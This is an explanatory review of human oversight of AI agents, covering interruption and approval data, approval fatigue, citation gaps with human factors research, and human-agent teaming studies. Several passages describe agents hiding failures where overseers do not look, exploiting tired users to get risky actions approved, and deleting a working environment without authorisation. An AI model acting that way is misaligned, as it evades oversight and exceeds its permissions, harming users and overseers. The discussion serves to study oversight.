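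People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which is similar to the kind of interruption InterruptBench simulates. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% when the user changed the requirements. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%.

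Of the 998,481 tool calls in the data on customers' agents, about 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% (about 8,000) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were less involved in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest work (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Anthropic acknowledges most of the study's limits. The data cover one company's models, from late 2025 to early 2026, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying records by hand. Claude also tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% is an upper bound. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the product had probably left before their 750th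 session.

The data also don't record whether a user interrupted before or after the damage was done, which is the most important question. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. That conclusion may be right, but it also suits a company that sells agents, and outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

For a similar reason, an approval rate alone can't distinguish careful review from careless review. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. If 5 of every 100 requests are bad, a careful user who rejects exactly those five approves 95%, while a careless user who rejects seven at random approves 93% and on average lets through more than four of the five bad ones.

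Even if a user approves each action carefully, the overall result may be bad. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* discusses an agent that caused a thirteen-hour outage by deleting and recreating a working computer environment to fix one problem. Nobody had authorised it to judge that this was the right fix. According to the article, a user can approve 47 operations in a row while nothing in the record shows where they lead.

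### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued that human oversight has a deeper problem than careless clicking: "oversight degrades the overseer". Starting from the irony of automation, they argue that people who use agents lose attention and a grasp of what the agent is doing, as well as skill in the task. Anthropic says oversight requires only that people be in a position to intervene, but their argument implies that using agents makes people less able to do so.

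Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that training on approvals could make matters worse. If developers treat an approval as evidence of success, tired users who approve confident, skimmable summaries will teach the model to write more of them. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also confine its failures to those parts of its work. The three researchers present this loop as a risk and don't show that any company's training has produced it.

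Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi give mixed evidence that overseeing agents wears people down. Several studies found that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, and that result is well established. Evidence about agents in particular is thinner and includes interviews and self-reports from developers, some of whom treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model concerns a different activity. To show the decline, researchers would have to measure the same overseers for months, and their paper cites no study that does so.

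They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better logs and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that no interface prevents fatigue over a long shift. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models and that current laws still require oversight. Their reply about logs and explanations has the most support so far, given the results of *Plan-Then-Execute*.

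Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest remedies that builders and employers could adopt. Builders could have users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions into one batch for review. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the task without AI. They could also plant known errors among an agent's requests to see whether the overseer catches them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people tend to dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. The employers' remedies don't help someone who uses an agent alone to rebook a train, because they have no colleagues to rotate with.

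### Choosing between consent, exception and later review

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish three oversight practices: steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards. The best choice depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action and whether the user is there to see it. The Internet Society's announcement of a webinar about their work, *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, adds that approval prompts and pause buttons work only when users can recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread.

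An example with invented figures shows how the choice between approval, notice and later review shifts. Suppose one action in 20 is wrong. An approval costs $1 of the user's attention and catches 60% of wrong actions. A notice that lets the user object costs 20 cents but catches only 20% in time, because the user is often away. A review at the end of the day costs 30 cents per action and finds 80%. When it finds one, all of the damage from a wrong calendar entry can be repaired, half of the damage from a wrong message, and none from a wrong ticket.

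| Action | Loss if wrong | Consent | Exception | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a calendar entry | $6 | $1.12 | $0.44 | $0.36 |
| Write to a colleague | $20 | $1.40 | $1.00 | $0.90 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $60 | $2.20 | $2.60 | $3.30 |

Consent is the cheapest choice only for the ticket, and that result depends on the user's attention. If fatigue cut the share of faults the user catches when approving actions from 60% to 20%, consent would cost $3.40 for the ticket and become the most expensive of the three. If the user were at the screen and would catch more than a third of the faults in time, exception would be the cheapest choice for the ticket.

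This favours asking rarely and only about actions that nobody can undo, where the argument for fewer approvals is weakest. If Anthropic's 0.8% held for a given agent, it would ask about once in 125 tool calls, and users might still read a request that rare. The Friday agent would ask more often, because most of its job is sending messages to other people. If those messages are held for a period before sending, management by exception gives the user a fair chance to stop them. A single approval for the batch of five would also interrupt the user less than five separate ones. Later review suits reversible work and lets the user notice patterns, such as an agent that always moves meetings to Monday.

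Companies that run agents already hold much of the data needed to test this. For every interruption, their logs can show how long after the disputed action the user stepped in, whether the action had already taken effect, and whether anyone reversed it. The companies could also follow the same users over time, instead of comparing newcomers with people who stayed for 750 sessions. To measure attention, which the logs don't capture, they could plant errors, provided that the harness blocks a planted action even when the user approves it. Independent researchers would need access to the records, since the companies have a stake in the answer. If experienced users who approve everything automatically still stopped most planted errors before they took effect, management by exception would deserve wider use. If they mostly stepped in afterwards, their 9% interruption rate would mainly measure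 how often they clean up after errors.

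## Which ideas were borrowed, and which reappeared without citation?

Aviation researchers studied approvals and vetoes long before language-model agents had permission prompts, and plan previews, step-by-step delegation and transparency displays have equally old precedents. Botti accuses agent builders of reinvention, mostly on the basis of such resemblances. But a builder may have read the original work, picked up the idea from a neighbouring field, or arrived at it independently. Reference lists give some evidence of which happened.

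### Ten works and what they cite

For the first five works in this table, the last column describes the work's full reference list. For the other five, it records only whether the work credits the earlier idea in the same row.

| Work | Feature | Closest earlier idea | What it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Five levels based on the user's role | Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | Robotics and recent AI papers, no human factors |
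| Cihon and colleagues | Autonomy scores from code | The same ten levels | Vehicle, aviation and medical-robot scales, and Horvitz |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Plan editing and checks on each action | Layton and colleagues' route planner | Human factors work on trust, none on planning |
| *Cocoa* | A plan whose steps go to user or agent | Miller's playbook | Horvitz and 1990s software agents, no human factors |
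| AMBIPOM | A plan the user edits as a diagram | Layton and colleagues' route planner | Horvitz and a Mars rover planner, no human factors |
| Li, Chiossi and colleagues | Three transparency levels, with timing and senses | Endsley's situation awareness | Credits Endsley |
| Simões-Marques | A four-level display of the agent's work | Ecological interface design | Credits Vicente and Rasmussen |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Six levels of autonomy | The car industry's self-driving scale | Credits the car scale |
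| Zheng, Dong and colleagues | Capability rated apart from permission | Bradshaw and colleagues' two kinds of autonomy | Doesn't cite Bradshaw |
| Mirsky and colleagues, for the AAMAS community | Five challenges for agents that work with people | Klein and colleagues' ten challenges | Doesn't cite Klein |

The first five reference lists contain 334 entries, none of them by Sheridan, Parasuraman, Endsley, Klein or Layton. By a strict count, four entries come from human factors research, all of them in *Plan-Then-Execute* and all about trust in automation.

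### Where the five user roles came from

Levels of autonomy are probably the best-known idea in human factors research on automation, so Feng and colleagues' five roles are a good test of whether agent designers cite that research. The PDF edition of their essay has 44 references, 38 of them from 2022 or later. They take their definition of autonomy from robotics, citing a 2005 book on autonomous robots and a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo. They credit Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind with the idea of grading autonomy by the person's involvement, and cite neither Sheridan nor Parasuraman.

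Cihon and colleagues don't cite them either, but Sheridan's scale is easy to recognise in their appendix, which compares levels of autonomy from five sources. One source is a 2021 scale by Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht, in which the person first approves the action, then can only veto it, then hears about it afterwards, and finally has no part in it. These steps match, in order, levels 5, 6, 7 and 10 of Sheridan's ten-level scale.

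Almost any scale from full human control to none will include a step for human approval. A veto is a less obvious step, so a veto in the same place on two scales suggests that the newer scale was based on the older. Feng and colleagues' roles have no veto step, which is consistent with their having developed the scale independently.

The missing step matters to a designer because, if the Friday agent holds its emails for ten minutes so that the user can object, the user is neither an approver nor an observer.

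Feng and colleagues also end each level with open questions for developers. Earlier researchers had partial answers to several of them:

| Open question | Earlier work | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| When should an agent consult the user? | Horvitz; Scerri and colleagues | A rule that weighs the expected loss against the interruption, and a plan for when nobody answers |
| How can users avoid meaningless approvals? | Olson and Sarter | Evidence that trained pilots miss conflicts even when they must consent, partly because of poor feedback |
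| What monitoring tools should an observer get? | Skraaning and Jamieson | A warning that operators with displays of an agent's activities noticed fewer deviations |
| How can people delegate productively? | Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues | Evidence that flexible delegation helps with four robots but not with eight |

They also suggest that a consultant-level agent may need a "training period" with its user. They don't cite O'Neill's review, which had found consistent benefits from practising together.

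None of this older work settles the questions for language-model agents. The older experiments also have no clear counterpart to the question of how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting a bored user to get risky actions approved, because experimenters scripted the machines, which had no aims of their own.

### Direct borrowing, often of one part

Li, Chiossi and colleagues borrow most openly. They take their three transparency levels from Endsley, and they use her field's methods for measuring awareness, such as asking people what the system is trying to do and what will happen next. They also share some of that field's caution, warning that no single measure captures all three levels.

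Cihon and colleagues borrow from engineering standards. Car standards define levels of automation by where the car can drive, who handles the driving and who takes over when something fails. A US standards body grades unmanned vehicles partly by how complex the mission is and how difficult the surroundings are. Cihon and colleagues derive their own two headings, impact and oversight, from these and similar scales. This let them use decades of thinking about levels without drawing on human factors research, but they missed that field's evidence about how automation affects the person using it.

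He, Demartini and Gadiraju borrow directly from human factors on trust, but not on delegation. They cite *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, and use the old terms "misuse" and "disuse". They also cite a 1992 paper by Lee and Neville Moray whose title includes "allocation of function in human-machine systems", that is, who does what. But their review of earlier work cites it for the link between trust and reliance. For delegation they cite a 2019 paper from a machine-learning conference.

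### Inheritance through human-computer interaction

Most of the older work that these papers cite in common comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Only three works from before 2000 appear in more than one of the five complete reference lists. Pattie Maes's 1994 article on agents that reduce work and Henry Lieberman's 1997 paper on interface agents each appear in two, and Horvitz's 1999 principles appear in three.

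Feng, Pu and colleagues borrow Horvitz's vision of a person and a program sharing control, and He, Kim and colleagues borrow his idea of planning together. Cihon and colleagues mention the costs and benefits of interrupting someone, but leave initiative out of their scoring. None of them adopts Horvitz's calculation of when to ask. In *Cocoa*, for example, the agent pauses wherever the plan gives a step to the user, regardless of what is at stake.

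Another likely route is *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, which Saleema Amershi and colleagues published in 2019, but none of the five reference lists includes it. The lists for *Cocoa* and AMBIPOM do include later papers that Amershi co-wrote, so the guidelines may have influenced both without being cited.

He, Kim and colleagues also cite MAPGEN, a 2004 system from research on automated planning. Two decades before their paper, operators were already using it for the demanding job of planning the Mars rovers' activities, working out plans back and forth with the software. Related ideas also came through machine learning. Feng, Pu and colleagues point to methods that train a model to defer to a human expert, which is close to what teaming researchers call adaptive automation.

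Of the 115 references in *Cocoa*, 11 date from before 2000, so lack of interest in old work doesn't explain the gaps. The 11 include Donald Knuth's 1984 paper on writing programs as readable documents, a 1997 debate between Maes and Ben Shneiderman about software agents, and two works on Socratic questioning in psychotherapy. *Cocoa* also borrows from computational notebooks, the documents in which data scientists run code one block at a time. Its designers either didn't look in human factors or found nothing there that they wanted to cite.

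### How a newer lineage forms

There are already six citations among the five papers. The five-roles paper by Feng and colleagues cites Cihon and colleagues and *Cocoa*. *Cocoa* cites the five-roles paper and *Plan-Then-Execute*, and AMBIPOM cites the five-roles paper and *Cocoa*. In two of the six citations, K. J. Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang are citing their own work.

Later researchers can then learn only part of an idea's history. He, Kim and colleagues call people who only review plans in a chat window "passive consultants" and people who edit them "active collaborators", and credit Feng and colleagues for these terms. A student who follows those references to find the origins of the user's role will reach an essay from 2025, then work from robotics and Google DeepMind, and may never come across the ten levels of automation.

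Literature review methods can also exclude older work. Zhu and colleagues drew their design principles from papers published since 2019, so Klein and colleagues' 2004 list could not have been included. The publication venue may also affect which work is cited. Two of the five papers appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, and none appeared in a human factors journal. CHI reviewers are more likely to ask about missing CHI papers than about missing experiments with pilots, though nobody has tested whether this explains the missing citations in these papers.

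### What a missing citation can show

He, Kim and colleagues don't cite *Plan-Then-Execute*, although it had appeared a year earlier at a conference in their own field and reported how badly people edit agents' plans. So distance between fields can't fully explain missing citations. Researchers also overlook papers in their own field, or know of them and leave them out.

People who face similar problems also arrive at similar designs. Programs have long shown an "Are you sure?" prompt before deleting a file, and a programmer could add the same prompt before an agent's purchase without having read about Boeing pilots. In the AMBIPOM study, He, Kim and colleagues found that better editing tools moved people's effort from writing plans to verifying them. This fits the older point by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that automation changes people's work, and both are probably right because they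 observed the same effect.

Five papers are far too few to measure how common this lack of citation is. Even if 45% of all comparable papers cited Sheridan, Parasuraman or Endsley, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of five randomly chosen papers did. These five are also not a random sample, since they are well suited to comparison with teaming research.

It is also unclear how many human factors citations to expect. If human factors made up 2% of the literature relevant to these papers, citing without regard to field would have produced about seven human factors works among the 334 entries, not many more than the four that are there. If the share were 10%, it would have produced about 33, and the gap would be hard to dismiss.

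This method also can't be used on most of the people the critics accuse, because a company that adds an approval prompt to a coding agent doesn't usually publish a reference list with it. Some of its designers may have trained in human factors, and interviews with them would be better evidence about products than research papers are.

A larger study could still settle the question for research papers. Two people would independently code a few hundred randomly chosen papers on language-model agents, recording the feature, the closest earlier idea and the sources cited. They would then check what each of those sources cites, to catch older ideas that were borrowed through an intermediary, as with Simmler and Frischknecht's scale.

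### What was lost

A missing citation does most harm when the older work contained a negative result. He, Demartini and Gadiraju started from the finding that language models plan poorly alone but can help a sound planner, and proposed that people could be that planner. Layton and colleagues had tried something close to this with airline pilots, who were highly skilled planners, and seeing a ready-made route seemed to lead some of them to accept a poor one. The groups were small, but the result suggests an obvious extra condition for He and colleagues' experiment, in which participants would write down what they wanted before seeing the agent's plan. In the experiment as run, every participant began with a plan the agent had written.

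They could also have reached that idea without Layton. They cite a 2021 paper on "cognitive forcing functions", devices that make people think before they accept a machine's advice. They describe these as a way to calibrate trust, but didn't include one in their experiment.

Their own suggestion is that future agents first simulate the whole task, so that the user can review the plan together with its result and decide whether to step in. This might have exposed the wrong itinerary in the Japan task. But it would also give the user an even more finished proposal than the one that narrowed the pilots' search, so it needs to be tested against planning first.

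Researchers can omit a paper's negative results even when they cite it. Feng, Pu and colleagues summarise *Plan-Then-Execute*, by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, as showing that user involvement during execution "can significantly boost agent performance" but requires mental effort. The paper does emphasise that benefit, after allowing for the quality of the plan. However, checking only the execution made almost no difference to the results when averaged over all six tasks.

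Feng, Pu and colleagues also rediscover a weakness of management by exception. They object that manual interruption in earlier agents depends on "persistent awareness of where the agent has erred", a dependence that had already worried aviation researchers. To avoid it, they have the agent settle a plan beforehand, which they expect to make harm easier to anticipate. They could have learned from the older studies that people also overlook faults in plans.

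He, Kim and colleagues propose countering the fatigue they saw in their participants by having the software suggest the next action and offer one-click repairs. Judging by the pilots, a tired user may accept a suggested repair as readily as the original mistake. The researchers also propose automatic warnings when the output of one step doesn't fit the input of the next, which is safer because the software does the checking.

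## What studies joining the two fields have found

Some researchers deliberately apply teaming research to language-model agents. Feigh's comparison and the intent-communication scheme of Li, Chiossi and colleagues are conceptual examples. Others have asked teaming experts to judge design rules, paired people with a language model in a shared task, or rerun old group experiments with models as group members. So far, this work has done more to identify what to design than to show which designs help.

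### Guidelines from teaming experts

Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, drew up 24 guidelines for people and language-model agents that work together. They presented them at AAMAS, the multi-agent conference, but also cite Klein and colleagues' ten challenges, O'Neill's review and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. They worked in three phases:

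1. Fifteen experts on human-AI teaming watched a video of Operator, an OpenAI agent that carries out tasks on websites. They then turned two existing sets of design guidelines into requirements for an imaginary agent that would be a better teammate.
2. Yurrita and colleagues reviewed 93 empirical papers and extracted 481 design recommendations. They merged these with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines.
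3. Ten more experts each read about a mishap between a person and an agent, and thought of actions that could have prevented it. Five answered a survey and five thought aloud. Their comments led to mergers that reduced the list to 24.

The workshop experts complained that existing guidelines dealt almost entirely with the AI. The new guidelines also give tasks to the person, the team's designer and the organisation, such as training staff and auditing teams. Their order follows the stages in which psychologists say human teams develop, from setting up the team to finishing a job, with learning and handling emotions throughout.

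Four of the 24 correspond closely to the main ideas of teaming research. The examples are from the Friday task:

| Idea | Guideline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "Enable team situational awareness through transparent execution" | The agent shows that the client hasn't agreed yet |
| Shared intent | "Break down and scaffold the task collaboratively" | Before any email goes out, user and agent settle that "clear" means move |
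| Directability | "Course-correct LLM agents that stray from team goals" | The user stops the agent from cancelling the lunch |
| Negotiated task allocation | "Coordinate interdependent tasks through shared initiative" | Either can propose that the user phone the client before the agent buys a ticket |

The workshop experts wanted step-by-step explanations from the agent, though one didn't want "an explanation for every click". Experts consulted later worried that explanations and lists of sources could make people rely on an agent too much. Yurrita and colleagues therefore changed "explanations" to "information" in a guideline on checking the agent's output. The change was sensible because a language model's stated reasons may leave out what influenced its output.

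On shared intent, the experts wanted the agent to consult the user when it was uncertain, for example about whether a product was gluten-free. This advice addresses the same problem as Horvitz's rule for when to ask, but it doesn't include a calculation.

The experts' ideas on directability included requests for consent and limits on which websites the agent can visit. They also thought an agent shouldn't make payments or modify files. Taken literally, this advice would stop the Friday agent from buying a ticket and a coding agent from writing code.

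Control over tasks was expected to move between person and agent, with a proper handover each time. Yurrita and colleagues note that most current systems have fixed workflows and roles. They suggest borrowing methods from multi-agent research for forming teams and recording commitments, but don't build such a system.

### What experts can and can't validate

Experts can judge whether guidelines are clear, overlap or leave something out. In the survey, for example, some raters were neutral about the clarity of guidelines on setting up a team. Yurrita and colleagues then replaced "Adapt the interaction medium to the context" with "Select the interaction medium based on team needs".

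The experts also doubted that some of the guidelines apply to travel assistants, which matters for the Friday task. They considered every group of guidelines relevant to a coding assistant and a legal assistant, with only minor doubts. For a travel assistant, survey participants twice rated the guidelines on developing a strategy irrelevant, and someone in the think-aloud sessions rejected those on coordination. These groups contain the guidelines that match shared intent and task allocation. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?" They saw booking a trip as a single transaction, whereas the guidelines are written for a continuing relationship. A person who gives the same agent their calendar every week does have such a relationship, so the objection applies to some travel assistants more than others.

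Expert ratings can't show that an agent built with the guidelines works better. Nobody built such an agent, and no group tried to prevent the mishaps without the guidelines. Participants could also read an example action for each guideline, which may have given them some of their ideas. Yurrita and colleagues dropped one participant whose answers had deteriorated, probably from fatigue, which left nine raters. Even if all nine approved, about a quarter of all such experts could still disagree.

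All 25 experts were academics, and experts can share a mistaken expectation. For example, pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often consented without noticing conflicts, even though requests for consent seem an obvious safeguard. The 93 papers that Yurrita and colleagues found don't make up for this limitation, because studies of agents were still scarce. Their search covered any work in which people collaborated with language models, including models that only converse.

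### Sharing a kitchen with a language model

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and intend. It is mutual when each partner models the other.

One study adapted Overcooked, a cooking video game that researchers often use to study cooperation between people and machines. A person and an agent each controlled a chef in a narrow, ring-shaped kitchen and made three kinds of burger under a time limit. The burgers shared ingredients, so picking up bread didn't reveal which order a chef was working on. Beef cooked for too long set the pan on fire. The team earned 15 to 25 points per burger and lost 10 for serving a wrong one or missing an order.

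The agent ran on GPT-4o mini. A language model is too slow to choose every step in a live game, so fixed rules handled routine cooking and the model stepped in to change priorities or deal with surprises. In the version with theory of mind, the model also reviewed the game at regular intervals, wrote a short note about the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and used it to adjust the agent's behaviour. The note resembles the partner model that Mirsky and colleagues recommend, but it is written in free text.

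Each person played three games with each version of the agent. Zhang and colleagues also assigned people at random to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. People chose from 11 ready-made messages by clicking buttons, and the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words. Of 80 people who took part, 68 provided valid data. The table shows the average of each person's best score:

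| Who could send messages | Without theory of mind | With theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the scores. It had seemed to help in a preliminary test, where the agent played with a rule-based program and averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call that test conclusive, but each version played only ten games and the scores varied widely, so a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

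People did feel that the agent with theory of mind understood them better, although the effect was small (0.34 standard deviations). Nobody had told them which version was which. They judged understanding mostly by whether the agent's actions complemented theirs, rather than by its messages. When they could send messages, they also found the game easier with this version, though they scored no higher.

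Feeling understood is an unreliable sign that the team is doing better. It may also be a risk, since people in the smart-lock experiment who felt better understood accepted more faulty answers.

Communication seems to have hurt performance. Teams with two-way messages scored about 15 points fewer than teams with none, the value of one lettuce burger. They also had 0.77 more failures on average, such as fires and missed orders, than teams in which only the person could write. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game and said messages added to their workload. Most people who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them, though some said the messages helped them avoid duplicating the agent's work.

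People wrote so little that the main practical difference between the groups was probably whether the agent wrote to them. The two groups that received its messages scored about nine points lower than the other two, though this estimate is rough because each group had 16 to 18 people.

The burden of communicating with the agent also depends on the game. A player has to steer with the keyboard, click messages with the mouse and read replies while the beef cooks. Someone who has asked an agent to clear their Friday can answer a question whenever they like, so the result applies less to them than to people who supervise several agents at once or work in the same document as an agent that keeps commenting. The result also suggests that an agent can communicate through its actions. If the user can see it working through the Monday slots, a message announcing this adds little.

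### Agents as remote colleagues

In *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers design and study language-model agents as "remote human collaborators". They base this on human teams that work at a distance, and take their theories mainly from computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people work together through computers.

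The comparison rests on a few similarities. Remote colleagues don't share a room and communicate through limited channels such as text, so they have to state what people in an office pick up by looking around. Decades of research describe how such teams keep track of who is working on what, and who does the extra work of coordinating. On the Friday task, that work includes remembering which colleagues have replied and which still need to hear about the change.

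Yao and colleagues state where the comparison fails. Agents have no lived experience, can't be held to account socially, and make mistakes that remote colleagues rarely make, like inventing citations. Agents could also do things that are hard in human teams, such as keeping a permanent memory that records where each fact came from, or working under a task contract that software can read. A contract for the Friday agent might specify "keep the lunch, spend at most £40, buy nothing until the client agrees", and the harness could check each action against it.

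The paper proposes a three-hour workshop and reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that findings about remote teams hold for agents. One potentially important difference is that a remote colleague will usually remember a correction from last month, whereas an agent may lose it through compaction or a change of model. Yao and colleagues call the analogy a heuristic and treat which older theories still apply as a question to investigate.

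### Old group tasks with new members

The direct way to investigate this is to repeat an old experiment with agents in place of some of the people. *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration* (2025) introduces software for doing so and reports a trial with 16 participants on a classic task called Shape Factory. Each player can make one shape cheaply but receives orders only for other shapes, so everyone has to trade. Sixteen participants are enough to show that the software works, but a study of that size could detect only very large differences between conditions.

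*CollabSim* (2026) puts language-model agents into Shape Factory and three other established tasks, including the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route to a follower. The runs contain several agents, so they can show whether models trade and share information competently with each other, but they are weaker evidence of how a model works with a person. In the basket experiment, for example, pairs of models performed differently from pairs of a person and a model.

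*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment comparing human and machine partners. Participants, each randomly assigned to work with another person or an AI agent, made advertisements for a think tank. Both kinds of pair chatted live and edited the same text and images on the same screen. This design separates the effect of the partner from the effect of the software, which a comparison between an agent and no agent can't do. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) extends the platform used in this experiment so that researchers can define a whole experiment in one file. Other laboratories can then rerun it with a newer model, which is useful because models change quickly.

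These studies come from human-computer interaction and related fields, not from the human factors laboratories that built the drone simulators. Borrowing those simulators would also leave some questions unanswered. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human agent teams* (2025) reports on a survey of test platforms by researchers at Michigan and MIT. Of roughly 100 platforms, 58 had one person and one agent, and only eight had many of both. People led in most cases, only two platforms let either side lead, and the team's dynamics stayed the same over time. Most of these tasks couldn't show a researcher whether a language model can negotiate who does what.

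### What "team" means in this literature

Researchers use "team" for very different arrangements, so evidence from different studies is easy to combine wrongly. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this by comparing what papers on human-AI teaming appear to be about with what the researchers studied. They collected 419 records from titles and abstracts and read 86 papers in full.

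Of the 86 papers, 74 were initially classed as likely to contain core evidence, meaning direct evidence from an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After the papers were read, 38 of the 74 kept that classification. Another 16 helped explain a mechanism without reporting such an arrangement, 12 were background or theory, and eight didn't describe the arrangement clearly enough to identify it. Four papers that had looked marginal turned out to contain core evidence, bringing the total to 42, just under half of the 86.

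The full texts described these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Papers |
|---|---|
| One person and an AI | 27 |
| Several people working as peers, with AI | 23 |
| Workplace or organisation | 8 |
| Experts and clients, including clinics | 5 |
| Governance | 2 |
| Classroom groups | 2 |
| Background papers | 10 |
| Unclear or none | 9 |

Of 27 papers that pair one person with an AI, 14 used team terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes, so readers can't tell from these terms whether a study involved several people. Shi and colleagues contrast two medical studies. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos with AI support. In the other, simulated intensive-care teams of four worked with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study can show how AI affects cooperation between doctors and nurses.

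Studies of one person and one AI are the right evidence for someone using one agent alone, provided the AI does part of the work. Often it doesn't, as in the 25 papers where Shi and colleagues classed the AI as an adviser, because a person who accepts or rejects advice isn't sharing the work. So fewer than half of the 86 papers probably report joint work in O'Neill's stricter sense, which requires interdependence, though the audit didn't count this directly.

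Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output, a detail that affects what a result means. If only the user sees the Friday agent's report, a study of it concerns one person's reliance on an agent. If colleagues can see it too, they may correct it, or assume that the user has already checked it.

The percentages apply only to these 86 papers, which Shi and colleagues chose for variety rather than at random. Their labels are also uncertain. One pair of coders agreed on the arrangement in 9 of 16 papers and another pair in 7 of 15, and a lead researcher then decided. Shi and colleagues also found that language models often sort papers wrongly from titles and abstracts, but the uncertain labels weaken that finding. Four runs, two each with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, and their answer differed from the final label in 20 of those.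 Some of those labels may be debatable, but the models did miss teams of several people more often than pairs, so agreement between models can't replace reading the papers.

### How to measure joint work

A success rate is a poor measure of how well a person and an agent work together. *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel at the main human factors conference, started from the claim that older ways of evaluating these teams no longer capture how they interact. Microsoft's CollabBench project measures efficient communication and good coordination as well as task success.

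**Correction effort** is the time people spend putting right what the agent did. It belongs in a simple sum:

time saved = time alone − (instructing + watching + correcting)

Suppose a user needs 45 minutes to clear their Friday schedule alone. With an agent, they spend 5 minutes giving instructions, 5 watching and 10 making corrections, which saves 25 minutes. If they learn a week later that a client never agreed to the change, and spend 30 minutes apologising and rebooking, they have lost 5 minutes overall. Researchers should therefore follow a job until any resulting problems are resolved. Platforms such as Pairit record messages and shared edits, but researchers would have to ask users about a phone call to an angry client.

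Appropriate reliance means accepting the agent's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Counting how often people approve good and bad actions measures part of this, but not whether they would have done better alone. Measuring that requires some participants to decide before they see the agent's choice. Suppose that in 100 decisions, the agent is right and the person wrong in 20, and the person is right and the agent wrong in 10. Someone who always follows the agent gains 20 correct decisions and loses 10, for a net gain of 10. Someone who follows it in 15 of the 20 and resists in 8 of the 10 gains 15 and loses 2, for a net gain of 13 with less reliance. Deciding first may make people more careful, so a separate group should work without that step.

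To measure recovery from misunderstanding, researchers would plant errors, such as an instruction with two plausible meanings. They would record who noticed the problem, how many actions the agent took before then, and which effects could not be undone. An agent that misreads 12 requests in 100 and recovers from ten leaves two unresolved, while one that misreads 5 and recovers from one leaves four. A count of errors alone would favor the second agent, even though it leaves more unresolved. Zhang and colleagues, for example, counted pan fires but did not report how quickly teams put them out.

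**Retained skill** is what the person can still do without the agent. Researchers would test people alone before and after several weeks, and compare them with people who did the same work without an agent:

skill lost = change without the agent − change with it

If people who work alone improve from 80 to 84 on such a test while agent users fall from 80 to 74, the agent has left its users 10 points worse off. Comparing only the agent users' scores before and after would show a loss of 6. The test should cover skills that users still need. Few people will miss the ability to compare forty trains, but a user who now mistakes "Friday is tricky, let me see" for a yes can't supervise the agent either.

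Long-term effects are also the least studied. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 empirical studies published between 2007 and 2024 and found that most concerned roles and coordination, while few examined how teams form or improve over time. Most experiments last about an hour, and the kitchen session lasted only 20 minutes, too short a time in either case for anyone to lose a skill.

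Researchers should report these measures side by side instead of adding them into one score, because an improvement in one can come from a decline in another. For example, if users stop checking the agent's work, correction effort falls immediately, but the errors they miss show up in the reliance figures or are found later by the client.
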